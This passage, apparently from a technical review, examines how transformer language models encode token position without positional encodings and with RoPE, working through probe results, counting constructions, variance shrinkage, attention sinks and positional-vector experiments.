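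Each prompt listed 20 objects in boxes, in sentences like "the hat is in Box C". A linear probe on the activation at each box letter, halfway through the network, predicted the item's place in the list, from 1 to 20. Accuracy was 94.8% for the RoPE model, 91.6% with windows added and 82.7% for the hybrid, compared with 5% for guessing. After further training on longer texts, accuracy was 94.9%, 92.7% and 83.9%. A probe for the object in the box was about 99% accurate in all three models, so the hybrid's lower accuracy was specific to order.

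The probe could have relied on a count of items or on a rough token index. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because each sentence takes roughly the same number of tokens. Either way, the probe had to tell apart 20 places in a short list, so its 82.7% accuracy doesn't show whether a probe could distinguish token 6,000 from token 6,100.

The same study tests whether the model uses position information, and does so more directly than shuffling can. It copies activations from the end of one prompt into the model's run on another prompt with a different list. If the correct box was third in the first list and the model now names the third box in the second list, the copied activation encoded a place in the list and the model used it. This happened in 17.6% of trials with the RoPE model and 10.0% with the hybrid. The answer followed the object's name more often, in 56.6% and 68.6% of trials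 respectively.

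## How the causal mask reveals position

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask puts the token index into the activations of transformers without positional encodings. Under the mask, attention at token m averages m vectors. Researchers have worked out four effects of increasing m that later layers could detect: the first token's share of the average falls, the average vector gets shorter, averages at neighbouring tokens become more alike, and attention scores come to favour recent tokens.

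Most of the derivations assume uniform attention, where each of the m tokens gets the weight 1/m. Attention is nearly uniform in untrained models but not in trained ones. Chi and colleagues calculated that in a randomly initialized network with GPT's settings, the attention scores have a variance of about 0.008 around zero, so a typical score changes a token's weight by only about 9%.

### Counting from the first token

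Kazemnejad and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer without positional encodings can count. They chose the first layer's weights by hand and needed only three coordinates of the residual stream. The first coordinate is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the BOS token at the start and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0 and will hold the result.

One attention head does the work. Its key matrix reads only the first coordinate, so every token has the same key. Whatever the query is, it has the same score against every available token, and softmax gives each of the m tokens the weight 1/m. The value matrix reads only the second coordinate, so BOS has the value 1 and every other token has 0. The weighted average is

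(1/m) × (1 + 0 + … + 0) = 1/m,

and the head writes it into the third coordinate. If BOS is token 1, the coordinate holds 0.25 at token 4 and 0.002 at token 500.

The feed-forward network then turns 1/m into m. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on a general result that a ReLU network with enough neurons can approximate any function, and don't give weights for this step. With x = 1/m as its only input, the network's graph is made of straight segments, so it can follow the curve m = 1/x by joining the points (1, 1), (1/2, 2), (1/3, 3) and so on.

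Once a coordinate holds a token's position m, later layers can compute distances between tokens. In a second construction, the query at token m has the entries (1, −m) and the key at token n has the entries (n, 1). Their dot product is n − m, so when token 6,000 attends to token 5,990, the score is −10 plus any contribution from content. This position term equals ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1, although the model does not use ALiBi.

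The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models on a set of artificial commands. The NoPE model's patterns were most similar to those of a model with T5's learned distance bias, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. The researchers concluded that NoPE models use relative position in practice. But the measure used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one matching pair per layer could make two models look similar. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the NoPE model computes a position index, because a model that first counted and then subtracted, as in the second construction, would have attention patterns that depend on distance.

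Counting works only if the first token differs recognisably from the rest, so it fails on a text that repeats one token without BOS. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) prove a stronger result in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. They let a token's position m affect the attention scores in any way, and even supply the total length n, but keep position out of the values, the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. Such a network can't output the fraction m/n, and its worst-case error is at least 1/2, no better than that of a network that always outputs 1/2. When every token is the same, attention averages identical values, and because its weights always add up to 1, changing them doesn't change the average.

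Kazemnejad and colleagues note that a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt can play the same role as BOS, so in practice there is nearly always an anchor.

A noisier version of the count appears even with random weights. Suppose attention is uniform and each value vector consists of d independent random numbers with variance 1, except that BOS always has the same vector b, of length √d. Along the direction of b, the average at token m is

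√d/m, plus noise of about 1/√m.

The first term is the signal, which comes from BOS. The noise comes from the other m − 1 tokens, whose projections onto b are random and partly cancel. The signal is √(d/m) times as large as the noise. With d = 768, it is about 9 times the noise at token 10, about 3 times at token 100 and equal to it at token 768. So with a fixed first token, even an untrained model noisily encodes the index along a fixed direction. The hand-chosen weights remove the noise because they give every other token a value of zero.

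### Vectors that shrink

Chi and colleagues fed random vectors, with no special first token, into the first layer of an untrained network, so neither training nor the content of a text could supply the position signal. They tracked the variance of each coordinate of the attention output. When the coordinates average zero, this variance determines the vector's typical length.

Every entry of the input vectors and weight matrices is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Layer normalization first rescales the input coordinates to a variance of 1. A coordinate of a value vector is a sum of d of these, each multiplied by a random weight of variance σ², so its variance is dσ². Averaging m independent values divides that by m. The output matrix then forms another sum of d terms with random weights, which multiplies the variance by dσ² again:

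variance of each output coordinate at token m = d²σ⁴/m.

With GPT's settings, d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance at token 1 is d²σ⁴, or about 0.094. At token 10 it's 0.0094, and at token 512 it's 0.00018, so the attention output at token 512 is about 1/23 as long as at token 1. Without the mask, every token would average over all L tokens, and the variance would be d²σ⁴/L at every position. Chi and colleagues give this as the reason that BERT can't be trained without positional encodings.

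Layer normalization would erase this difference in length if the residual stream held only the attention output, but it also holds the token's input vector. That vector has a variance of σ² = 0.0004 per coordinate at every token, so it accounts for this share of the total variance:

σ² / (σ² + d²σ⁴/m) = m / (m + d²σ²) ≈ m / (m + 236).

The token's own vector accounts for 0.4% of the activation at token 1, half at token 236 and 68% at token 512. Early activations consist mostly of attention output, and rescaling doesn't change the proportions.

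A probe needs some way to detect this mixture. For any fixed set of weights, the attention output varies a little more in some coordinates than in others. Chi and colleagues show that after normalization, coordinate j has the variance

(mσ² + c_j) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴),

where c_j depends on the weights and equals d²σ⁴ only on average. If c_j happens to be 10% above average, the variance is 1.10 at token 1, 1.05 at token 236 and 1.03 at token 512. One coordinate is a faint clue, but a probe can combine several hundred of them.

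The derivation also assumes that all the tokens are different, which Chi and colleagues acknowledge is false for real text. Repetition limits the shrinkage. If two randomly chosen tokens match with probability p, the squared length of the average is proportional to

p + (1 − p)/m

instead of 1/m. With p = 1%, the squared length at token 100 is 2% of its initial value, and at token 1,000 it's 1.1%. Without repetition it would have fallen to 1% and 0.1%. After a few hundred tokens, then, the length barely changes any more.

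To test whether the effect persists after training, Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer model without positional encodings on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still spread almost evenly and the variance fell with position much as the formula predicts, but the higher layers did not follow the formula. Chi and colleagues suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position, which would also explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes did worse in the final layers.

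### Neighbours with nearly the same average

The position signal could also be in how the activations compare with one another. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, start from the fact that tokens 19 and 20 average nearly the same vectors, while tokens 1 and 20 don't. Suppose attention is uniform and the value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The averages at tokens n and m, with n the smaller, have n vectors in common. Their dot product is n × (1/n) × (1/m) = 1/m, and their lengths are 1/√n and 1/√m. Their cosine similarity is therefore

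(1/m) / (1/√n × 1/√m) = √(n/m),

which is the formula that Dawes and colleagues use for attention over the whole text, in other symbols. At token 20, the similarity is 0.97 with token 19, 0.71 with token 10 and 0.22 with token 1.

Zuo and colleagues also extend the argument to unequal weights. Because the weights add up to 1, adding a token usually takes weight away from the tokens that both averages share, which lowers the dot product. This is only a tendency. In their simulations with random weights, nearby vectors were reliably more similar only when the weights varied little.

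To measure the pattern, they defined an adjacency score. For each token, the score considers every pair of positions up to that token and gives the fraction of pairs in which the nearer position has the higher similarity to the token. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. They trained six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters and no positional encodings on four tasks that require order: adding numbers of up to three digits, reversing a string of digits, finding the first occurrence of a digit, and giving the new order of a rearranged sequence. The prompts had at most 22 tokens.

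At the input to the first layer, the scores were between 0.47 and 0.58. In untrained models they were at least 0.97 after every layer. In trained models they were between 0.76 and 0.99, and were highest in the second and third layers. Zuo and colleagues interpret this to mean that trained models keep the pattern early on and gradually discard it. Transformers without a causal mask didn't have the pattern.

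They then applied the same score to the variance of each vector, to test whether the shrinkage that Chi and colleagues described still puts the tokens in order. In untrained models it did, with scores of at least 0.90 after every layer. In trained models the results were mixed:

| Task | Similarity, layer 2 | Variance, layer 2 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
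| Addition | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| First occurrence | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| New order | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

On three of the tasks, the variances in the last layer are in nearly random order, while the similarities are still mostly in sequence. So these trained models can't be carrying position to the last layer through variance alone. But variance did about as well as similarity on the first-occurrence task, and after layer 1 it scored higher than similarity on every task except addition. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that the shrinkage survives training mainly in the lowest layer.

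Zuo and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes to predict a token's position in inputs of 32 random digits. Each probe used the whole activation, its variance, or its cosine similarity to the activation at the last position. To prevent memorisation, they trained the probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4. Cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer of both trained and untrained models. In layers 2 to 6 of the trained models, variance did worse than the whole activation.

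I think the probe result is weak evidence about what the network can use. Token 10 can't attend to token 32, so the network can't compute the similarity between them while it processes token 10. The network can compare token 32's vector with all the earlier ones only when it processes token 32, and the comparison would indicate how far back each of them is, not the index of token 32. Comparing a token with the first one would give its index, since the similarity between tokens 1 and m is 1/√m, but the probes didn't use that feature. Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither similarity nor variance is likely to explain fully how the models reach perfect accuracy on tasks that need exact positions.

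### Scores that favour recent tokens

Attention scores are dot products, so similarity between neighbouring activations can make attention favour recent tokens. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that this happens even in a network with no parameters. In the September 2025 version of the proof, each layer scales its input vectors to length 1 and uses them directly as queries, keys and values. The network's inputs are random vectors with many coordinates, so the vectors for different tokens are almost at right angles.

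In the first layer, a token has a score of 1 with itself and about 0 with every other token. Softmax raises e to each score, so the token's own vector gets e (about 2.72) parts of the weight and each earlier token gets 1 part. Leaving out the residual connection, the output at token m is

(e·v_m + v_1 + … + v_{m−1}) / (e + m − 1).

Now take an earlier token n. The vector v_n enters its output with e parts and the output at m with 1 part. The n − 1 vectors before it enter both outputs with 1 part. The dot product of the two outputs is

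(e + n − 1) / [(e + m − 1)(e + n − 1)] = 1 / (e + m − 1).

The n has cancelled. Without normalization, token m would have the same score in the second layer against every earlier token. But the second layer first divides each output by its length, which at token n is

h(n) = √(e² + n − 1) / (e + n − 1).

This length falls as n grows, so dividing by it gives a larger score. At token 10, the scores are 0.25 against token 1, 0.49 against token 5 and 0.67 against token 9. The preference for recent tokens thus comes from the same shrinkage that Chi and colleagues described. Normalization makes the vectors equal in length, but their original lengths still affect the scores. Kim and colleagues prove that the ordering also holds with residual connections, and when the input vectors share a common component.

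The resulting scores depend on both the query's position and which earlier token it is compared with. The score against the previous token is 0.67 at token 10 and 0.95 at token 100, though the distance is the same. The scores are therefore neither a relative position signal like ALiBi's penalty, which depends only on distance, nor a plain index.

Earlier theoretical work, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had found the opposite preference. It showed that stacked layers of causal attention favour the start of the text, and more so with depth. This happens even with uniform attention. After one layer, token 1 makes up 1% of the average at token 100. The second layer averages 100 vectors that all contain some of token 1, which raises its share to about 5%, and a third layer raises it to about 14%. In simulations without normalization, Kim and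 colleagues also found that attention concentrated on the first tokens as the network got deeper. In their proof, adding normalization reverses the preference.

The strength of the preference depends on the scale of the scores. Standard transformers normalize vectors to a length of about √d and divide the scores by √d, so a token's score with itself is √d instead of 1. In a revised version of the proof that uses this scaling, e becomes e^√d. At d = 64 that is about 2,981, so each token attends almost entirely to itself. The second-layer scores at token 10 then differ by less than 0.3% between token 1 and token 9, and when Kim and colleagues simulated ten random vectors of this size, the preference was too small to see. It became clear once the input vectors shared a component that gave every pair a cosine similarity of about 0.5. This case is arguably more realistic, because the token vectors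 of trained models typically point in similar directions.

Kim and colleagues checked the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without positional encodings, following the pattern through each step of its first layer. After attention and normalization, the similarities rose steadily toward the most recent token, as predicted. The feed-forward network then reversed the pattern, and the next normalization restored it. They have no explanation for this. In the second layer, the attention scores favoured recent tokens, as the proof predicts.

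That last result goes beyond the proof, because the model's query and key matrices could have come out differently. A network without parameters in effect has identical query and key matrices. Dawes and colleagues point out that in real models the two matrices start as independent random numbers, so similar activations don't get higher scores on average until training aligns the matrices. In their models, which alternate NoPE layers with short-window ones, the scores in the NoPE layers hardly depended on distance at the start and came to favour recent tokens early in training.

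### What a linear probe could read

The four accounts are compatible because they describe the same average in different ways. They differ in what a probe would need to read the position.

| Account | What varies with the index m | Can a linear probe read it from one activation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | BOS's share of the average, 1/m, along a fixed direction | Yes, as 1/m |
| Shrinking variance | Squared length, proportional to 1/m | No |
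| Neighbour similarity | √(n/m), between the activations at n and m | No, it takes two activations |
| Recency preference | Attention scores in the next layer | Only if attention writes the result into the activation |

Variance alone fails the linear test for the reason given in the earlier toy case. The count works because BOS always shifts the activation in the same direction, by an amount that depends on m.

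A linear probe that can read 1/m can't necessarily read the token index m. Suppose one coordinate holds exactly 1/m. On 512-token inputs, the best linear prediction of m from that coordinate has an R² of only 0.09. Its typical error is 141 tokens, against 148 for always guessing the average. A probe trained to predict 1/m would have no error. Once a feed-forward layer has converted 1/m to m, a linear probe can read the index directly. So a linear probe for the index can fail even when the activations represent position linearly, if they represent it as 1/m rather than m.

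Haviv and colleagues' results also bear on the counting account. In the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the index is available after the first layer, but a nonlinear probe on Haviv and colleagues' trained model did no better than a random baseline there. The model evidently hadn't learned that construction, at least in its first layer, though a noisier count could still have been there. Chi and colleagues attribute the probe's failure to numerical difficulty in training it, because most variances in the first layer are tiny, around 0.00005.

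### Why precision falls with length

The difference between neighbouring positions in the count is

1/m − 1/(m + 1) = 1 / (m(m + 1)).

1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009, while 1/1000 and 1/1001 differ by 0.000001. An error of 0.0001 in the coordinate 1/m therefore shifts the estimate of position m by a hundredth of a token at position 10, by 1 token at position 100 and by about 100 tokens at position 1,000. A feed-forward layer that converts 1/m into m needs a slope of about 110 in magnitude near token 10 and about a million near token 1,000, and it multiplies any noise in its input by the same factor.

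The number format can also add noise. Chi and colleagues trained their model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of slightly under 1%. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, which corresponds to roughly 8 tokens at position 1,000. The spacing is wider if the same coordinate also holds a much larger value.

The variance signal loses precision more slowly. At position 1,000, the 5% error from the earlier toy case is about 50 tokens, not counting the effect of repeated tokens, which flatten the curve. Chi and colleagues use the flattening of d²σ⁴/m to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes made larger errors on later tokens. They expect models without positional encodings to have trouble tracking position in extremely long inputs.

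Similarity has the same weakness, as the formula suggested for token 1,000. Dawes and colleagues also measured similarities in an untrained network on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. In layers that attend to the whole text, later activations were so alike that similarity could not distinguish most distances between tokens. Dawes and colleagues note that Zuo and colleagues tested only about 30 tokens, where the pattern is clearest.

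Every account predicts that errors grow with length, so we can't use the errors that Haviv and colleagues saw to determine which account is right. The prediction matters for users in long chats, because a model that relied on these signals alone could distinguish token 100 from token 200 far more easily than token 6,000 from token 6,100.

### Position in networks that have learned nothing

Chi and colleagues trained a probe to predict token position from the activations of a frozen network with random weights, and it succeeded. This is still the clearest evidence that the architecture supplies position. The inputs were random vectors instead of text, so the probe couldn't learn typical openings or memorise sequences.

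In Zuo and colleagues' untrained models, probes that used variance or similarity found position, but the probe that used the whole activation did worse. They took this to mean that untrained models contain no fixed, absolute position signal, which seems to contradict Chi and colleagues' result. However, the two set-ups differ a lot, and a small probe could easily miss the signal under Zuo and colleagues' conditions. Chi and colleagues trained their probe for 5,000 steps on 32 sequences each, about 82 million vectors in all, while Zuo and colleagues used 1,600 training samples. Zuo and colleagues' probe also had to transfer to digits it had never seen, and an untrained network gives those digits vectors unrelated to the ones in the probe's training data. With only five digits, p in the repetition formula is 0.2, so the squared length at token 32 would fall to about 22% of its initial value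 instead of 3%.

Decoding position from a trained model's activations therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to represent position. If a probe finds the index in a NoPE model, the model may have learned to count, or the index may be an unused by-product of averaging.

Comparing models before and after training helps to tell these apart, but Zuo and colleagues' results are mixed. Training weakened the similarity pattern, as we'd expect if it were a by-product that the model doesn't need. But in layers 2 to 6, training also changed which features worked. The whole activation went from worst to better than variance, which suggests that training put position into another form that neither length nor similarity captures.

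A linear probe on a model with BOS would be a sharper test. In the toy case with random weights and 768 coordinates, the trace of BOS is no larger than the noise by token 768. If a linear probe for 1/m did much better than this noise would allow in a trained model of the same size, training probably produced weights that pick out BOS, as the hand-chosen ones do.

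## The part of an activation that depends only on position

Averaging can separate the effect of position from the effect of the words. Researchers can run a model on thousands of unrelated texts and average its activations at token 300 in one layer. The texts have different words at that point, so the effects of the words mostly cancel, leaving what the activations have in common. This average is the positional vector for position 300 at that layer.

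### Averaging the words away

Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong published a general version of this idea in 2023. They split the activation h at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the average activation over all texts and positions. The positional part, pos(t), is the average at position t across the texts, minus μ. The text part, ctx(c), is the average across the positions of text c, minus μ, and reflects things like the topic. The residual is what remains after subtracting these three terms from the activation, and it includes most of what is specific to one word in one place. Statisticians use the same split, called two-way analysis of variance, to separate the effects of two factors on a measurement.

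Take two texts of three tokens each, in a model whose activations have only two coordinates:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | (2, 6) | (3, 5) | (7, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Text B | (0, −2) | (5, −1) | (7, 0) | (4, −1) |
| Average over texts | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (7, 2) | (4, 2) |

The bottom row holds the positional vectors, followed by μ = (4, 2). Subtracting μ from the positional vectors gives positional parts of (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 0). The text parts are (0, 3) and (0, −3). For the first token of text A, μ, the positional part and the text part add up to (1, 5). The activation is (2, 6), so the residual is (1, 1).

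A linear probe can recover position in this example. Adding 2 to the first coordinate and dividing by 3 gives 1.33, 1.67 and 3 for text A, and 0.67, 2.33 and 3 for text B, which all round to the right position. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, so for any weights w, the mean of w·h across texts at position t is w·p(t), where p(t) = μ + pos(t) is the positional vector. If the positional vectors advance steadily along the direction w, the probe's average output does too. Individual outputs vary around these averages because the words differ, and the probe succeeds if this variation is small compared with the steps between positions. Along the first coordinate, the steps are 3 and the variation is at most 1. If the texts had differed by 6 along that coordinate, as they do along the second, the same probe would have confused the text with the position.

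Conversely, no linear probe can beat guessing at a layer that has the same positional vector at every position, as with the shrinking random vectors in the earlier toy case. Counting from BOS gives positional vectors that lie on a straight line, but they get closer together as m grows because 1/m changes more slowly.

### Spirals and helices

Song and Zhong found that in popular transformers the positional parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, that spans only a few dimensions. The curve is nearly at right angles to the text parts, so a probe aligned with it picks up little of a text's topic. How well the probe can read a single token's position depends just as much on how widely the residuals scatter along the same directions, which the near-right angle doesn't determine.

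In GPT-2 the curve is visible before the first layer, in the table of learned position vectors. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) plots the small model's 1,024 vectors along the three directions in which they vary most. The plotted vectors form a helix, and the three directions account for about 90% of the variance, although each vector has 768 coordinates. Yedidia also plotted eight other GPT-2 models and found a helix in all but the largest, GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's versions, the first hundred or so positions are further apart than later ones and lie partly outside the three directions. Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots as an outlier.

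A linear probe could not read position from a circle alone, because the projection onto any direction in the circle's plane rises and falls as the position advances. A helix also moves steadily along its axis, and a weighted sum can track that movement. This fits the linear regression by Wang and Chen, which was off by about one token on the same kind of vectors. Yedidia had no explanation for the helix. Commenters on the post suggested that layer normalization might rule out a straight line, because rescaling removes differences in length. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that this helps the model cope with normalization.

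The helix is still present in the middle of the network. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, averaged the activations of GPT-2 Large over 128 texts and several layers, and the helix was clear in every pair of the six main directions. In LLaMa-7B, which uses RoPE, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. A signal like 1/m would produce this kind of crowding. But they averaged over only 64 texts for LLaMa, which would leave about an eighth of the words' effect, since that effect shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. Some of the cloud may come from this remaining effect.

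GPT-2 also makes new copies of its position signal. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, identified four attention heads in the second layer of GPT-2 small and one in the third whose output tracks the token's index. For a given word, a fixed linear function of the position vector from the table accounts for between 61% and 67% of the variation in each head's output. The heads write the signal mostly in new directions, since at most 19% of the positional part of any head's output lies in the ten directions that hold almost all of the original signal. The new signal is also a curve, with one coordinate that changes steadily with position and another that bends.

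Three of the five heads put most of their attention on BOS, whose value vector is the same at every position. The weight they give it depends almost entirely on position, so their output is largely a fixed vector whose size depends on position. The hand-built counter of Kazemnejad and colleagues works in much the same way, although in GPT-2 the position dependence comes from the position table.

### From the first four tokens to the rest

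Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used positional vectors to follow position through models that have no such table. They trained six variants of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, for another 50 billion tokens on texts of 2,048 tokens. Three variants had unrestricted attention, one with no positional encoding, one with RoPE and one with ALiBi. The other three limited attention to a window of the last 80 or 512 tokens. They then averaged activations over about 32,000 texts, which leaves well under 1% of the effect of the words.

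After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, and the vectors for all later tokens looked nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly over all positions.

Uniform attention can't explain the first result unless the first token is special. If the values have the same average at every position, any equal-weight mean of them has that average too, so every positional vector is the same. Dong and colleagues show that a preference for certain tokens makes the vectors differ. Suppose half of all tokens have the value 1 and half have 0, and a head attends only to the 1s whenever it can reach one. At token 1 the head can attend only to that token, so its output averages 0.5 across texts. At token 2 the output is 1 if either token is a 1, so the average is 0.75. It is 0.875 at token 3, 0.94 at token 4 and 0.999 at token 10. The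 average changes a lot over the first few positions and hardly at all after that. This also fits the failure of Haviv and colleagues' probe at the first layer, since telling four positions apart out of 1,024 barely reduces the average error.

In models with attention windows, distinct positional vectors spread outward from the start of the text, because a token can get one only when its window reaches a token that already has one. With a window of 512 tokens, the number of distinct vectors grew by about 512 with each additional layer, and all later tokens shared one vector. A vector counted as distinct if its cosine similarity with that shared vector was below 0.99.

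To test how much depends on the first tokens, Dong and colleagues removed all or part of the values that attention collects from them and measured perplexity. They removed the whole value, the positional vector μ + pos(t), or only pos(t). Removing only pos(t) leaves the token with μ, the positional vector of an average position.

| Model | Intact | Tokens 1–4: whole value removed | Tokens 1–4: positional vector removed | Tokens 1–4: only pos(t) removed | Later tokens: positional vector removed |
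| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama, NoPE | 7.56 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 13.36 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 | 12.28 | over 1,000 | 6.24 |
| NoPE, trained from scratch | 11.03 | 224.74 | 263.53 | over 1,000 | 20.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | 17.20 | over 1,000 | 8.4 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | 37.92 | over 1,000 | 6.62 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 217.13 | 8.04 |

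The later tokens are tokens 4 to 256 in the first two rows and 32 to 256 in the others. Removing pos(t) alone raised the TinyLlama NoPE model's perplexity on the same later tokens to 10.23.

The NoPE TinyLlama stops working without the positional vectors of its first four tokens, but removing everything else from those tokens' values raised its perplexity only to 8.20. Removing the positional vectors from tokens 1 to 4 also changed those beyond token 256, whose average cosine similarity with the originals was −0.18, compared with 0.91 after removal from tokens 4 to 256. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens serve as anchors from which later tokens get their position. The low similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model that has stopped working will have unusual activations whatever the cause.

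### Whether the model was reading position

The removals show that the models depend on something in the positional vectors of the first tokens, but it may have little to do with reading an index. A positional vector contains everything that is the same at one position in every text. If every text begins with BOS, the activation of token 1 is identical in all of them, so removing its positional vector removes the entire activation.

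The first token also has a special job. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere, and most models put much of it on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Ning and colleagues found that its activation is far longer than the others in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMa. In LLaMa this happens to nearly any token in the vocabulary that comes first, not only to BOS. (The first token is also one source of the position signal in RoPE models, according to Ruscio and colleagues.)

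Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested what makes the first token an attention sink. They ran the smallest GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens and measured how much of the attention from tokens in the second half of each text went to the first token. The average in layers 4 to 11 was 56%. When they erased the identity of the first token and kept its position vector, the figure stayed at 56%. When they gave it the position vector of the second token instead, the figure fell to 1.7%. So the sink in GPT-2 depends on position, but only on whether a token is first. A model could use that distinction constantly without using the difference between token 6,000 and token 6,100.

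The table suggests that much of the damage comes from breaking the sink. In the RoPE TinyLlama, removing the whole value of the first four tokens doubles the perplexity, while removing only pos(t) raises it above 1,000. If the damage came from losing information about position, removing the whole value would do at least as much damage. More likely, the values of sink tokens normally add little. Without pos(t), the first tokens have the value of a typical token, and every head that puts its attention on them adds this unwanted vector to the rest of the text.

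The later tokens in the NoPE TinyLlama follow the same pattern. Removing their positional vectors raised perplexity to 13.36, but removing their whole values, positional vectors included, raised it only to 8.97. So at least part of the first increase must come from feeding the network vectors unlike any in training. The NoPE model trained from scratch shows no sign of this effect, since the two removals raised its perplexity to similar levels (20.91 and 22.36).

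The effect on attention scores is harder to attribute to the sink. Dong and colleagues subtracted the positional vectors from each model's queries and keys and recomputed the scores. The sink disappeared, and so did the NoPE model's tendency to attend less to tokens further back. The RoPE model's scores also became flatter, even though RoPE itself makes scores depend on distance. This decline with distance involves all the tokens in a text, so the positional vectors of ordinary tokens must help produce it. Dong and colleagues didn't feed the altered scores back into the model, so the calculation can't show how much the model's predictions depend on the decline.

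### Repairing the vectors

Positional vectors stop working properly, without any intervention, when a text is longer than those the model was trained on. On books, the NoPE TinyLlama's perplexity rose from 11.92 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096, and the RoPE version failed similarly. The positional vectors beyond 2,048 tokens quickly became unlike the earlier ones. Only two of the six variants, both with attention windows, kept their predictions stable, and the later vectors in those two continued to resemble the earlier ones.

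Dong and colleagues then repaired the NoPE model without retraining it. At the fourth layer, they subtracted the positional vector of every token after the first four and added one from the trained range. They stretched the range so that token 4,000 got roughly token 2,000's usual vector, and made the new vectors 10% larger. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, although at 2,048 it rose from 11.92 to 13.54. At 8,192 tokens, with a fivefold stretch, it was 73.79, which is poor but far better than with no repair.

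This is better evidence of use than the removals, because the words and the anchor tokens stay the same and the model recovers when only the positional vectors change. But it doesn't show whether the network needs information about roughly where each token is, or only needs vectors of a familiar kind in order to attend normally. The sink may again be involved. In Llama 3, attention to the first tokens fell from 0.467 within the trained length to 0.005 near twice that length, and *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) also traces the failure of RoPE models on long texts to the sink token. It would help to give every late token the same familiar vector, such as that of token 1,000, a test Dong and colleagues don't report. If that repaired the model equally well, the order of the vectors would hardly matter.

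They found another way to stretch the vectors, by multiplying only the attention scores that involve the first tokens by 1.2. The positional vectors stretched by a factor of about 2.4, and perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 9.82 on a sample of web text. Counting from BOS would produce this kind of effect. If attention is uniform except that the first token gets k times the usual weight, its share at token m is k/(k + m − 1), the share it would normally get at token 1 + (m − 1)/k. Every token then looks about k times closer to the start than it is.

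Adler and colleagues ran the removal experiment with the best controls. They studied the position signal that five heads of GPT-2 write for later layers, found the 20 directions that hold most of it, and deleted them from the output of those heads only. The original position vectors stayed in the residual stream. The model's loss rose by 0.0117, which is about a 1.2% increase in perplexity. Deleting the same directions from the other heads in the second layer raised it by 0.0003, and deleting 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011.

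The harm is tiny next to a perplexity of 1,000, which makes it easier to interpret because the model still works and the loss is about ten times what an arbitrary deletion of the same size causes. It was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028, and absent for the later pieces of a word. Adler and colleagues infer that the signal helps the model continue sequences, especially numerical ones. Probing would have been a poor way to find the heads that matter, because a probe could predict position with an R² of 0.56 from the output of a head outside the group, where the position vectors accounted for at most 4% of the variation. Gemma-2, a Google model with RoPE, had no comparable group of heads in its early layers.

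## Position in models with rotary encodings

Most open language models use RoPE, so RoPE models are the best available guide to the systems people talk to. Position encoding is becoming less uniform, though. Some models mix RoPE layers with NoPE layers, and *Shifting Mechanisms* lists others, such as Gemma 3, that rotate at different speeds in different layers.

### Why the scores contain only distance

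RoPE's rotations cancel except for the distance between the two tokens, and writing out one pair of coordinates shows what else the score contains. If the query's pair is an arrow of length a at angle α and the key's is an arrow of length b at angle β, then for tokens at positions i and j the pair contributes

a·b·cos((α + iθ) − (β + jθ)) = a·b·cos(α − β + (i − j)θ).

The attention score is a sum of such terms, each with its own θ.

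Adding 1,000 to every position number therefore changes no attention score, apart from rounding, so a RoPE model has no access to the position numbers themselves. If its activations encode a token's index, the network must have computed it from the number of preceding tokens or from the distance to a token it can recognise, normally the first.

The lengths and angles a, b, α and β in the formula come from the activations, and RoPE doesn't prevent them from varying with position. In the first layer they depend only on the tokens, but in later layers they also depend on what earlier attention has added.

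### How the index gets back in

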